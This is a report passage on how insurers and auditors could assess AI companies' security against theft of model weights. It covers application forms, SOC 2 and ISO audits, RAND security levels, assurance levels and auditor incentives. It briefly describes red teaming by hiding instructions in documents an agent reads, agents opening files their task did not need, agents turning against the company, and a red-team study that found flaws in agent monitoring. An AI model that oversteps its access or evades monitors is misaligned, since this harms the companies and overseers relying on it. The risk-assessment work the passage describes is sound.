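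Live data would reveal the most about day-to-day practice. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers get it from cloud companies and AI developers, which already hold records about their business customers. These records could show how often a customer changes its access keys, whether it has switched off the developer's safety filters, and whether its agents stop for human approval when they should. An insurer assessing a bank that uses an AI agent would then have evidence from a third party.

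Judging security from records works less well when the applicant is the AI developer, because the records come from the company under assessment. A cloud supplier could confirm some of them, but only for the hardware it runs. The developer would also have reason to share as little as possible, since a live list of the accounts that can read its model weights would be valuable to a thief. It could instead send the insurer only totals, such as the number of transfers each month and the number that lacked a second approval, and let an auditor check them against the original logs.

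### What application forms leave out

Nearly every insurer uses a proposal form, so the questions on these forms are a fair guide to what insurers think matters. Before his thesis, Woods and colleagues compared 24 forms, dating from 2008 to 2016, that British and American insurers and brokers had put online. They counted how many forms had a question about each item in two catalogues of good practice. One was ISO/IEC 27002, an international standard that describes security controls of every kind. The other was the CIS Controls, a list of 20 measures in order of priority from the Center for Internet Security, an American non-profit.

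Of the 24 forms, 23 had a question on protection from malicious software, 22 on compliance with legal duties, 19 on backups and 18 on encryption. Only eight mentioned incident response, and none of those eight mentioned insider threats.

The gaps were wider against the CIS Controls. The Center regards the first five as essential and recommends that organisations start with them. Three of the five had no matching question on any form: listing authorised devices, listing authorised software, and controlling administrators' privileges. Only one form mentioned administrators' privileges, and only for social media accounts. Controlling these privileges is a large part of least privilege, but an AI company that neglected it could have given good, truthful answers to every question on these forms.

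The researchers suggested that insurers were asking about controls that reduce the losses they pay for. Policies usually covered outages, which backups shorten, and data breaches, which encryption makes less costly, but they did not usually cover the theft of intellectual property. Policies also tend to last one year, which favours controls that work at once over slower improvements in how a company is run. The researchers worried that a policyholder might take the insurer's questions as a guide to good security and neglect the risks its policy left out. They described this as moral hazard with the roles reversed, because the policyholder bears the loss.

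Some of the gaps may be smaller than they look. The researchers matched questions strictly, so a question about seven-character passwords did not count towards a control that calls for fourteen characters. Underwriters can also raise a missing subject on a call, and for large applicants they probably do. In his thesis, Woods found that underwriters considered access control important even though their forms had few questions about it. The forms also had relatively few questions about the control of staff before, during and after employment, which includes vetting, but underwriters considered this relatively unimportant. There were more questions about logging and monitoring, 34 across the forms he examined, though some of these concerned shop tills.

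### What insurers asked about AI in 2026

The American insurer At-Bay publishes its application forms, including the *Technology & Cyber Insurance Application* (June 2026), which has 38 questions. Several deal with multi-factor authentication (a login that needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone), which the applicant must say it enforces on all email and all remote access. Others list 17 remote-connection products and ask which the applicant uses, presumably because some have let in more attackers than others.

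Although the form is for technology companies, none of its 38 questions mentions AI, and none covers staff vetting, least privilege or logs. At-Bay does ask whether two employees must approve every payment over $25,000, but an AI company could answer yes and still let one engineer copy a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. The item most relevant to the theft of weights is a checkbox for "data loss prevention", which means software that watches for sensitive data leaving the network.

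At-Bay's *Cyber Insurance Application* (2026), which is for businesses in general, has no question about AI. At-Bay's *Technology & Cyber Short Insurance Application* (2026) has a box for companies whose technology produces "AI generated content", in a list that also includes social media and hardware repair. An underwriter can learn from that box what the company sells, but not how it protects its models.

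Other insurers have also asked about the applicant's business. According to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*, which dates from before 2026, Philadelphia Indemnity asked applicants what share of their revenue came from AI software and services. A more specialised application for AI software companies includes questions on whether the applicant builds its own models or uses other companies' models, and whether customers can retrain models or run agents inside its systems. The last question does bear on security, because letting a customer run an agent inside the network gives another outsider access.

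Large insurers also consider board oversight. In a checklist for brokers, Chubb advises them to find out what level of board oversight and "governance evidence" insurers expect. In the version for companies' risk managers, Chubb advises finding out what level "improves underwriting outcomes", so it evidently thinks such evidence can help an applicant. Minutes of a board meeting can show that directors discussed AI agents, but an underwriter would need other evidence to learn what the agents can access.

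Trout and colleagues propose a much longer set of questions. Underwriters would ask whether an agent recommends actions or carries them out, how its access rights are set, how often people overrule it, and what the company does with reports of near misses. They would also ask who manages AI risk, what powers that person has, and whether that person can explain the main safeguards. Trout and colleagues advise industry bodies to draft a standard form, which suggests that insurers had not settled on one by July 2026. In a survey they cite, nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In another, only one business in five said it had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys covered different groups, but the contrast suggests that the underwriters had not been asking detailed questions.

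An insurer can also avoid the questions by excluding AI from its cover. According to Phillips (2026) in *Viewpoint*, more than 60 American insurance groups have filed to adopt AI exclusions, though not all use them. Phillips regards a blanket exclusion as a sign that an insurer cannot adapt its underwriting. It may also be sensible for an insurer with few AI customers, since learning to assess them costs money.

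The published forms are mostly for small and medium-sized businesses. A leading AI developer would negotiate through a broker and answer questions written for it. Those questions are private and may well be better, but nothing in the public documents suggests that insurers have a shared list of controls for AI facilities.

### When an answer is false

Insurers rarely check the answers on an application form before selling a policy. Their main protection against false answers is the right to cancel the policy afterwards. At-Bay's forms require a senior executive to sign that the answers are true to the best of his or her knowledge "after reasonable inquiry", and state that any misrepresentation is grounds for rescission, which cancels the policy from its first day.

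The best-known example is a lawsuit by the insurer Travelers against International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois with 150 employees. In December 2020, hackers used an administrator's username and password to attack ICS with ransomware, which locks up a victim's data until the victim pays. ICS told Travelers about the attack when it applied for cover and said it had since improved its security. Travelers sold it a $1 million policy in April 2022, according to Reed Smith (2022), a law firm.

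Travelers had asked specifically about multi-factor authentication, and ICS's chief executive had to sign a separate form about it (JD Supra, 2022). In May 2022 ICS suffered another ransomware attack. Travelers investigated and alleged that ICS used multi-factor authentication only to protect its firewall, not its server or anything else (Insurance Journal, *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use*, 2022). Travelers sued in July and said it would not have issued the policy if it had known.

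The case ended within two months, when ICS agreed to the rescission. Insurance Journal (2022) quotes the agreement, under which no cover would be available "to any person or entity" for past, present or future claims. The court therefore never decided whether the answers were deliberately false or someone had misunderstood the question.

The threat of rescission gives executives a reason to check their answers before they sign, and a company that looks for gaps may fix them. However, the threat works only for questions the insurer asked. ICS lost its policy over a precise statement that an investigator could compare with the server. At-Bay's applicants make no statement about who can move model weights, so a company that doesn't restrict this has said nothing false.

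Rescission also gives insurers less reason to check a customer's security before an attack. If Travelers had tested the login on ICS's server in April, it could have demanded a repair before the attack in May. By investigating only afterwards, it avoided the cost of inspecting all the customers who never made a claim, and it still did not have to pay ICS's claim. This may be a reasonable way to run an insurance business, but the insurer finds the missing control only after the damage is done. If an AI company harmed other firms and its insurer then rescinded the policy, the victims would also have one less source of compensation.

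Yes-or-no questions on insurers' application forms can make it hard for a large AI company to describe its security accurately. At-Bay, for example, asks whether the applicant enforces multi-factor authentication on all remote access. If a company had 20,000 accounts and three were old test accounts without it, "yes" would be false, but "no" would be the same answer a company with no multi-factor authentication would give. An insurer could tell the two apart by asking how many accounts are exempt and checking the answer.

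### Testing AI agents instead of asking about them

At a panel reported by The Royal Gazette, an executive of the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re described two ways to underwrite AI liability. Insurers could study lawsuits and past losses, as they do for other risks, or they could "plug into people's AI systems and stress-test them". Trout and colleagues favour the second. They argue that AI changes so fast that records of past losses will always be out of date, whereas a test measures the system the customer is running now. They compare testing to measuring a car's braking distance instead of asking whether the car has brakes.

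They describe four kinds of test. A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing models. A performance evaluation gives an agent the work it will really do and counts its mistakes. In red teaming, specialists attack the agent, for instance by hiding instructions in a document it will read, to find out how much harm they could make it do. Chaos testing introduces a fault, such as false data from one agent, to see whether the agents around it contain the problem or spread it.

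Underwriters need to know how often losses will happen and how large they could be. Trout and colleagues would estimate frequency from performance evaluations and size from red teaming. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 2,000 realistic tasks inside an AI facility, and in four of them (0.2%) the agent opens files that the task did not require. If the company runs 500,000 such tasks a year, the underwriter can expect about 1,000 such incidents. If one in 500 incidents leads to an insured loss, and the average loss is $300,000, the expected cost is $600,000 a year.

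The test supplied only the first number in this calculation. The underwriter had to get the "one in 500" elsewhere, and doubling it would double the expected cost. Tests can also miss rare failures. Even if the agent passes all 2,000 tasks, its true overstep rate could be as high as about 0.15% (at 95% confidence), or 750 oversteps a year. Ruling out a failure that happens once in a million tasks would take about three million clean runs. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to learn from experience which tests best predict losses. Until then, an underwriter who relies on these tests is making an informed guess.

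The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company would gain if insurers adopted this approach, because its standard, AIUC-1, requires such tests every quarter. The standard is for businesses that deploy agents and does not include controls for the companies that supply the models. An AI company could use the same methods to test the agents inside its facility, but the tests would not show whether an employee or a supplier could take the weights.

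*Restricted AI Models and Opaque Benchmarks Threaten the Emerging AI Insurance Market* (Risk & Insurance, 2026) describes a different objection, which Gallagher Re raised in a June 2026 report by its head of cyber security, Ed Pocock. Benchmarks measure how well a model performs, but insurers need to know how it fails. The best models score 95% or more on some popular benchmarks, so the scores do little to distinguish good risks from bad ones. Developers also increasingly train models on the benchmark material, which raises scores without making the models more reliable. And a benchmark run on one model cannot show whether many customers who rely on it would suffer the same failure at once.

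Trout and colleagues largely agree with Gallagher Re about benchmarks, which they call "blunt instruments" that are of little use for pricing a particular system. They rely instead on the other three kinds of test, which address some of Gallagher Re's objections because a performance evaluation measures behaviour in the customer's own setting. Such an evaluation doesn't rule out shared failures, though. Twelve customers' systems could each pass their own tests and still all fail on the same day because of an undetected flaw in the model they share.

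Gallagher Re also worried about access. In April 2026 Anthropic released its model Mythos only to a vetted group of partners because of its skill at hacking, so most outside evaluators could not examine it. "If a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced," Pocock said, as quoted in Insurance Business' *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. This is a serious problem for an insurer whose customers might use such a model or be attacked with it, but less so when the developer itself applies for cover, because the developer can let a tester in. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, did test Mythos. Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers reward applicants who allow deeper access, though they accept that access brings its own security risks.

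Testing can also cause the loss that the insurer fears, as the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic showed. Before an insurer requires red teaming of a highly capable model, it needs to know how the company would contain the test, which it can't learn from an outside scan.

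## What an independent security audit can establish

An underwriter can learn about an AI facility's security without visiting it by reading the findings of an auditor who has inspected it. The leading AI developers already pay outside firms to examine parts of their security, and an insurer can ask to see the results. But most of these examinations are meant to reassure business customers that a supplier will look after their data, so an insurer may find very little in them about who could steal the model weights.

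### What the usual certificates cover

SOC 2 is an examination by an accounting firm under criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), a guide to those criteria, the company describes for the report a system it uses to provide a service, and its managers state in writing that the description is fair and that the controls work. The auditor tests the controls and gives an opinion on both statements.

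The managers therefore decide what the auditor looks at. They also largely determine the standard the auditor applies, which is whether the controls gave "reasonable assurance" that the company kept its commitments to customers and met the system's requirements. The AICPA has criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but a company need not include all five. An AI company that has promised to encrypt its customers' files can expect the auditor to test the encryption. It has probably never promised a customer that two people must approve every copy of an unreleased model, so the auditor may not test for that.

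A type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A type II report also covers whether they worked over a period. *Key Elements of a SOC 2 Report*, a guide from the audit firm Sensiba, says this is typically six or twelve months. If a company requires two approvals for each transfer, a type I auditor might confirm that the software required both on 30 June. A type II auditor would also check a sample of transfers made since January for the second approval. The type II report lists the tests and their results, so an underwriter can see any failures the auditor found.

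A company may leave its suppliers' controls out of the system description in its SOC 2 report. If it rents servers in someone else's data centre, the report might not cover the guards, locks or hardware there, and a reader would need the supplier's own report. SOC 2 reports are only for readers who know the system, such as customers, business partners and some regulators, so the public rarely sees one. The Journal of Accountancy notes that such a report helps a customer's managers assess a risk but does not relieve them of responsibility for it.

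The AICPA also offers SOC for Cybersecurity, a broader examination than SOC 2. It normally covers an organisation's whole security programme, including controls that suppliers operate, and anyone may read the report. A company can narrow that scope too, but the insurer of an AI facility would usually learn more from this report than from a SOC 2 report. Anthropic does not list SOC for Cybersecurity among the credentials for its commercial products.

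ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. The company chooses which parts of its business to cover, assesses the risks there, selects controls, and explains in writing why it left out any control listed in the standard's annex. A certification body checks this work and issues a certificate, usually for three years, with shorter visits in between. A reader can conclude that the company had an orderly way of finding and treating risks within the chosen scope. Managers still decide how much risk to accept, so two companies with the same certificate may protect their model weights very differently.

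ISO/IEC 42001 takes the same approach to managing AI systems. Anthropic (2025) presented its certificate as independent validation that it had a framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating the risks of its AI, including policies and processes for design and deployment. The standard deals largely with the effects an AI system has on people, so an underwriter would learn little from the certificate about who can log in to the servers that hold the model weights.

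A penetration test's findings apply only within limits that the client and testers agree on beforehand, such as the targets, methods and dates. If the client ruled out bribery and entry through the loading dock, a clean report does not show whether either would have worked.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic hold

Anthropic lists both types of SOC 2 report and both ISO certificates for its commercial products. OpenAI has a type II SOC 2 report for its API (the service through which other companies' software uses its models) and for the business versions of ChatGPT. Its ISO/IEC 27001 certificate covers the API, ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, and its ISO/IEC 42001 system covers its consumer and business products and its models. According to OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, independent third parties also audit its infrastructure regularly, sometimes by attacking it.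 A customer can't tell from that statement what the testers were allowed to attack or how far they got.

OpenAI sets the scope of its certificates product by product. Its *Product compliance status* (2026) is a grid that matches eight enterprise products with three audit programmes. OpenAI says its 2025 SOC 2 report covered January to June of that year, four named services, and every AICPA category except processing integrity. A 2026 report has replaced it.

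An audit limited to products leaves out the cluster that trains unreleased models and the store that holds their weights. Some of the controls the auditors tested may also protect these systems, since the same staff logins could give access to both, but a reader can't assume so. Brundage and colleagues call it a boundary mismatch when a company protects its public service well but leaves its weight storage, training systems or code more exposed. They point out that thieves have already taken research secrets from at least two leading AI companies.

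### Five security levels, each with its own attacker

None of these certificates specifies which attacker the company should be able to stop. The RAND study of model weights, by contrast, sorts hacking operations into five classes by their resources and skill, and defines a security level (SL) for each.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, least privilege, access logs |
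| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders | Approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, software that restricts how staff use the weights |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on outgoing data, protection of weights while the chips are using them |
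| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. To build the list, RAND asked experts how likely each class of attacker was to succeed with each of the 38 routes to the weights, then put each defence at the lowest level where the route it guards against became a realistic danger. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since drawn up a similar set of five levels for know-how, based on 44 routes.

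The levels show how little a certificate of ordinary good practice proves. RAND describes SL2 as mainly security fundamentals and the latest industry best practices, carried out thoroughly. SL2 does not address insiders, and approval by several people is required only from SL3. A company could therefore follow good practice everywhere and still have an engineer who can copy a model without anyone else's approval.

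The gap is wider for attacks by states. Eight of the 38 routes are probably open to state attackers but not to criminals or insiders, and someone writing a checklist to stop criminals has no reason to include them. States also collect software flaws that the maker has not discovered. An auditor who checks that a company installs every update promptly will find nothing wrong with a server that has such a flaw, because no update exists to fix it. RAND judged in 2024 that off-the-shelf products and standard industry principles could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

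A clean record is also weak evidence of security. Suppose a state tries to break into an AI company once every two years on average. The chance that no attempt falls within a six-month audit period is then about 78%, so the controls can pass every test without having faced such an attacker. If an attempt did succeed, the company might not know, because according to RAND, most intrusions by advanced attackers last for years before anyone discovers them.

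Better testing narrows the gap, and RAND demands more of testers at each security level (SL). At SL2, outside reviews are enough. SL3 requires an elite outside team with a large budget and access to the design and code, and the team also tests what an insider could do. By SL4, the testers need experience of dealing with intelligence agencies and must try to extract the model weights. A company could describe any of these as a penetration test, so an underwriter should ask who the testers were, what they knew at the start and whether they tried to extract the weights.

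RAND's lists also include some existing standards. SL3 requires NIST SP 800-171, the American rules for contractors that handle sensitive government information, and SL4 requires FedRAMP High, a strict American standard for cloud services that government agencies use. Each is one measure among dozens. RAND says its lists are not a compliance regime, and the experts it consulted disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An auditor can confirm that a company has every measure on the SL4 list, but whether those measures would stop an intelligence agency is a matter of judgement.

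### Turning the highest level into a standard

RAND thought in 2024 that no company could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project founded in March 2025, is trying to make SL5 achievable. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* reports more than 50 participants from AI companies, data-centre operators, chip makers and national security.

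Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published the first draft of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They wrote it as a set of additions to NIST SP 800-53, an American catalogue of controls that high-security organisations already use. They assume an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft concentrates on work that a company has to start years ahead, such as work on buildings and chips. They want AI companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to do so.

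In the draft's design, the company's most sensitive network has no connection to the outside world. The weights stay in enclaves within that network. Each enclave is inside a single building and runs only code that the company has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data should prevent a theft of weights even if every other protection fails, and any larger transfer has to leave on an encrypted disk. Two people must authorise critical operations. These restrictions would be severe, and according to the draft they may make training across several sites impractical.

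Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge in the draft that they do not know whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. They note that today's commercial AI chips don't offer all the protection the design needs, and that the chips' makers don't plan for physical attacks. They have postponed measures aimed specifically at AI agents that turn against the company. The draft also makes the company's own chief security officer or a site security manager responsible for accrediting each building, whereas an insurer would want an outsider to do it.

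*AI Integrity* (2026) recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, write voluntary security standards for leading AI developers, including approval by several people and monitoring for insider threats. Until such a standard is finished, an auditor assessing an AI company's defences against state attackers has to choose most of the criteria, which makes different auditors' findings hard to compare. The lack of a standard also limits a proposal by Trout and colleagues for reinsurers to encourage insurers to treat certain standards as a sign of lower risk, and possibly as a minimum for cover. Insurers could easily adopt SOC 2 as that minimum, but most AI companies that need a large policy probably meet it already.

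### How much confidence an audit justifies

A security level describes how strong a facility's defences are, and an assurance level describes how sure the auditor can be of this. A very thorough auditor might establish beyond reasonable doubt that a facility reaches only SL2. Brundage and colleagues define four assurance levels (AALs), which differ in what the auditor sees and has to take on trust.

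| Level | Breadth and length | Access | What the auditor takes on trust | Feasible, as of January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | One AI system; weeks to a few months | Use of the model, company statements, a few internal documents, interviews with key staff | Most of what the company states | Now |
| AAL-2, moderate | One or more systems and wider company practice; months | Samples of logs, decision records, past incidents, interviews across teams | That the samples are typical and nobody is deceiving the auditor | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
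| AAL-3, high | The whole company; several years | All models, systems and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Perhaps early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | The whole company; continuous | Also tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections | Little beyond well-studied cryptography | Perhaps late 2027 |

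Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for companies near the state of the art and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. Their dates for the top two levels depend on large investments starting soon, and they consider AAL-4 infeasible for now. An AAL-1 audit mostly examines what a model can do, and its auditors rely heavily on the company's statements about everything else. A type II SOC 2 report could therefore be better evidence about access rights than an AAL-1 audit, provided its scope included the servers that hold the weights.

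The higher levels cover the whole company because a correct finding about one part can mislead a reader about the rest. An auditor may examine the flagship model and never hear about an experimental version on a research server with looser rules. Each part may also be secure on its own while the combination is unsafe. For example, the weight store might require two approvals for every transfer, while well-run backup software copies the store every night to a machine where one administrator has full control. The store and the backup software could each pass a separate audit.

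Brundage and colleagues estimate, with much uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. Anthropic earns $1 million in revenue about every eight minutes, but the same amount could be a large part of the premium for an insurer that provides a twelfth of one company's cover. The AI company is therefore the obvious party to pay for the audit, although this creates a conflict of interest.

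Staff time and access are probably scarcer than money. With good access, even a short review can be productive. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) report that one employee from each of the evaluators METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks with access to OpenAI's internal code, documents and about a dozen staff, and found several new vulnerabilities in its system for monitoring AI agents.

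### One claim at four levels

If an AI company tells its insurer that no single employee can copy the weights out, the auditor first has to define the terms. "Employee" should include contractors, suppliers' engineers with logins, and any AI agent that has an account. "The weights" should include backups and every version saved during training. "Out" has to cover carrying the weights away on a disk as well as sending them over a network.

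In an AAL-1 audit, the company would provide its written rule, a list of the people with access, and a signed statement that the software enforces the rule. The auditor would read these, interview the head of security and look for contradictions. A careful auditor would notice if, for example, the rule applied only to released models. The auditor could conclude only that the company has a sensible rule and that nothing in the documents conflicts with it. The audit could miss engineers bypassing the rule every week through an emergency account that the documents don't mention.

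At AAL-2 the auditor would look for evidence that the rule works. The auditor would sample transfers and their approvals, and check staff records to confirm that the two approvers are different people, since one engineer may have two accounts. The auditor could also ask an authorised employee to try to copy a harmless file the size of the model out of the system, and interview the engineers who regularly move weights, because they tend to know how people get around the rule.

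However, an auditor who checks only a sample can miss a problem by chance. Say the company keeps copies of its weights in 400 places, and in four of them one person can copy the weights alone. An auditor who examines 40 places at random will miss all four about two times in three. If an administrator can copy the weights and then delete the log entry, no sample of the log will reveal the copying. A company that wanted to deceive the auditor could also leave some places off the list.

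An AAL-3 auditor would not depend on that list, because with access to every system it could search for copies of the weights itself. It would also receive a live record of who opens them and an alert when someone grants a new access right. The company would also account for the use of its chips, since a large amount of unexplained computing might mean there was an undisclosed model with weights stored somewhere the rule did not reach. The auditor could then conclude that no single employee had been able to copy out any known set of weights during the period, and that no large hidden training run had taken place. The conclusion would still be wrong if an insider had tampered with the monitoring, if several people had worked together to mislead the auditors, or if someone had altered the hardware before delivery.

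At AAL-4 the auditors would check the hardware too. Chips would produce cryptographic evidence of the software they run, and specialists would take some machines apart to look for tampering. Any attempt to change the logs would be detectable. Several audit teams, independent of one another, would arrive unannounced, and employees could earn a reward for reporting a theft. Someone might still defeat these checks with a technique the designers hadn't thought of, or through an unknown flaw in the cryptography. No company can yet offer an insurer this kind of evidence.

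Even then, the claim could be true and the weights could still be stolen. Two employees might act together, or a foreign agency might steal the passwords of two people who have never met. To cover theft of the weights in these ways, the insurer would need to ask for a stronger claim, perhaps that no two people can steal them, which would make each level of audit harder.

The auditor's job can be easier with a design like the SL5 draft's, in which a single device limits all outgoing data, because the auditor can measure that limit instead of tracing the rights of every account. Copying a two-terabyte model would take a year at a limit of about 63 kilobytes per second. The auditor would also need to check that no other cable leaves the room and that guards stop people carrying out disks, both of which a person can inspect. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about limits on outgoing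 data. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and very disruptive to legitimate work.

### Findings that expire

An AI facility can change a good deal during a one-year policy. An auditor might confirm in March that no one acting alone can copy the model weights. In May the company opens a second data centre, copies the weights there, and gives an administrator account to the contractor who installed the servers. An insurer still relying on the March finding in June would be mistaken, even though the finding was correct when the auditor made it.

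A SOC 2 report states the period it covers. OpenAI's report covers the first half of 2025, so it becomes less informative about the company's current security over time. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the conditions on which each finding depends, and companies to report any change to those conditions. The finding would then drop to a lower status until the auditor had reviewed the change. Similarly, an aviation organisation has to apply for an amended approval if it changes so much that it no longer meets the requirements.

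For the claim about copying weights, the conditions might be the sites that hold weights, the software that enforces the two approvals, and the list of administrators. The first two change rarely enough for an auditor to review each change. The list of administrators may change weekly, so software would have to monitor it and alert the auditor to anything unusual. Brundage and colleagues suggest checking more often what changes faster. They recommend deep reviews once or twice a year for matters that change slowly, such as management and safety culture, extra reviews after a model release or a serious incident, and automatic monitoring for settings that can change overnight.

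It is hard to decide which changes should suspend an audit finding, and auditors of AI companies have not yet agreed on a threshold. If adding any new administrator suspended the finding, it would hardly ever be in force, and everyone would learn to ignore the suspensions. But if only adding a new data centre suspended it, the company could gradually weaken its controls without triggering a review. An insurer would also need the company to promise to report any downgrade, because otherwise the insurer might not hear of one until the policy came up for renewal.

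### The risk of letting auditors in

AI companies can reasonably object that an auditor with deep access is a security risk. RAND lists suppliers with access to information as one route to model weights, and an audit firm is such a supplier. Its laptops may be easier to hack than the AI company's. If the firm audits several AI companies, someone who breaks into its files could learn the weaknesses of all of them, and its staff might carry one client's ideas to another.

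Brundage and colleagues suggest using methods from other fields to protect a company's secrets during an audit. Auditors can work on the company's premises, using devices it issues and monitors, so that no files leave with them. Companies considering a merger already use "clean rooms", closed environments in which a few named people study a rival's secrets. They keep those people out of decisions where the knowledge would create a conflict. A company being audited can also divide the audit so that the person who studies the network never sees the staff files. Contracts and professional penalties give auditors a reason to keep what they learn confidential.

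Newer methods would let an auditor run tests without seeing the underlying material. OpenMined, a developer of privacy software, has tried this with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, using a protected area on an AI chip that kept each side's secrets from the other. So far it has worked only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Brundage and colleagues also want test environments that hide the auditor's tests from the company, which could otherwise prepare for them.

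These safeguards work better for files than for knowledge. An auditor who has read about a new training method will still know it after the audit, and the company can enforce a non-disclosure agreement only after a leak. But auditors can check many security claims without learning such things. To establish whether a single employee can copy the weights, the auditor needs the access records, the approval software and a way to test them, but doesn't need to open the weights or learn how the model works. A company can reasonably withhold the weights from this audit, but not the records. If a company refuses access without adequate justification, Brundage and colleagues want the auditor to draw an adverse inference, and an independent party to settle disputes about what counts as adequate.

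## Who pays the auditor, and what that does to the findings

An auditor with access to every log and server can still write a lenient report. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI companies usually give outsiders access to private information under individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. The companies can also strongly influence the assessment's timing, scope and publication.

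A company that hires its own auditor can look for a lenient one. It can write the contract so that the audit covers the public service but not the cluster that trains new models. If it dislikes the report, it can hire a different auditor the next year. An audit firm that wants to stay in business can work out what its client would like to read without being bribed or told.

Suppose an audit firm has four AI clients who each pay it $1 million a year (the figures are invented), and it discovers that one client's backup administrator can copy the model weights without anyone else's help. If the firm reports this prominently, it loses that client. If it calls the problem a minor exception, the client stays, but a theft might later expose the report and drive away all four clients. On these numbers, the firm earns more from the lenient report unless the yearly chance of exposure is above 25%.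 Serious thefts are rare and can stay hidden for years, so the real chance is probably far lower.

### An experiment with pollution auditors

It is hard to measure how far this arrangement distorts findings, because outsiders seldom learn what the auditor should have reported. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, managed to measure it at factories in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, many factories there with a high potential to pollute had been required to hire a private auditor, who measured their air and water pollution in three seasons of the year and reported to the state's pollution regulator.

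The rules were strict on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate from the regulator every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certificate over an inaccurate report. But factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one cost an estimated 40,000 rupees at the textile plants that made up most of the sample. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

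The researchers worked with the regulator to put about half of 473 factories under a new system. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineering colleges then repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers tied pay to how closely the auditors' readings matched the re-checks. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The remaining factories kept hiring their own auditors, and towards the end of the second year the colleges re-checked a sample of those factories too.

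Auditors whom the factories had hired reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for dust from boiler chimneys. The re-checks put the figure at 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a factory passes without looking too clean to be true:

| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Factory hires and pays the auditor | 73% | 19% |
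| Random assignment and central payment | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit under the old system and about 5% under the new one. Audit firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more violations at the factories that had not chosen them, so the improvement cannot be due to more honest firms joining the new system.

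About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured the pollution itself. It averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories under the new system, and nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings cuts the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly rose.

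The factories that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, probably because the regulator treated them much more harshly. When a reading was more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened to close the factory or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases. When a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, it did so in under 10%, so a factory slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor.

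The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and re-checks together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the bonus for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but this is weaker evidence because all the auditors in the new system became eligible for it at once. The experiment also ran for only two years, and Duflo and colleagues acknowledge that the effect might fade over a longer period, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with the auditors.

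### What carries over to AI facilities

In Gujarat, the firms that worked under both systems became much more honest once honesty was in their financial interest. This is the most useful result for anyone who relies on a security audit. It counts against some researchers' earlier argument that auditors who are deeply involved with a client are psychologically unable to stay impartial. An insurer therefore cannot solve the problem just by insisting on a respectable audit firm, because the firm's report may depend on who hired it.

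Reputation may matter more among a few large firms than among dozens of small ones. Duflo and colleagues accept this, but they think recent American history shows that reputation is not enough without oversight. They cite a comparison of two agencies' credit ratings for the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the agency paid by companies probably had more business at stake.

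Re-checks would be harder in security. Two teams that measure the same chimney ten days apart should roughly agree. Some facts about an AI facility can be re-checked in the same way, since anyone with access can count the accounts that can read the model weights, or the transfers in March that lacked a second approval. But if a second team breaks in during a penetration test where the first one failed, the first may have been careless or the second lucky. Bonuses for agreeing with a second team would reward auditors for guessing its opinion.

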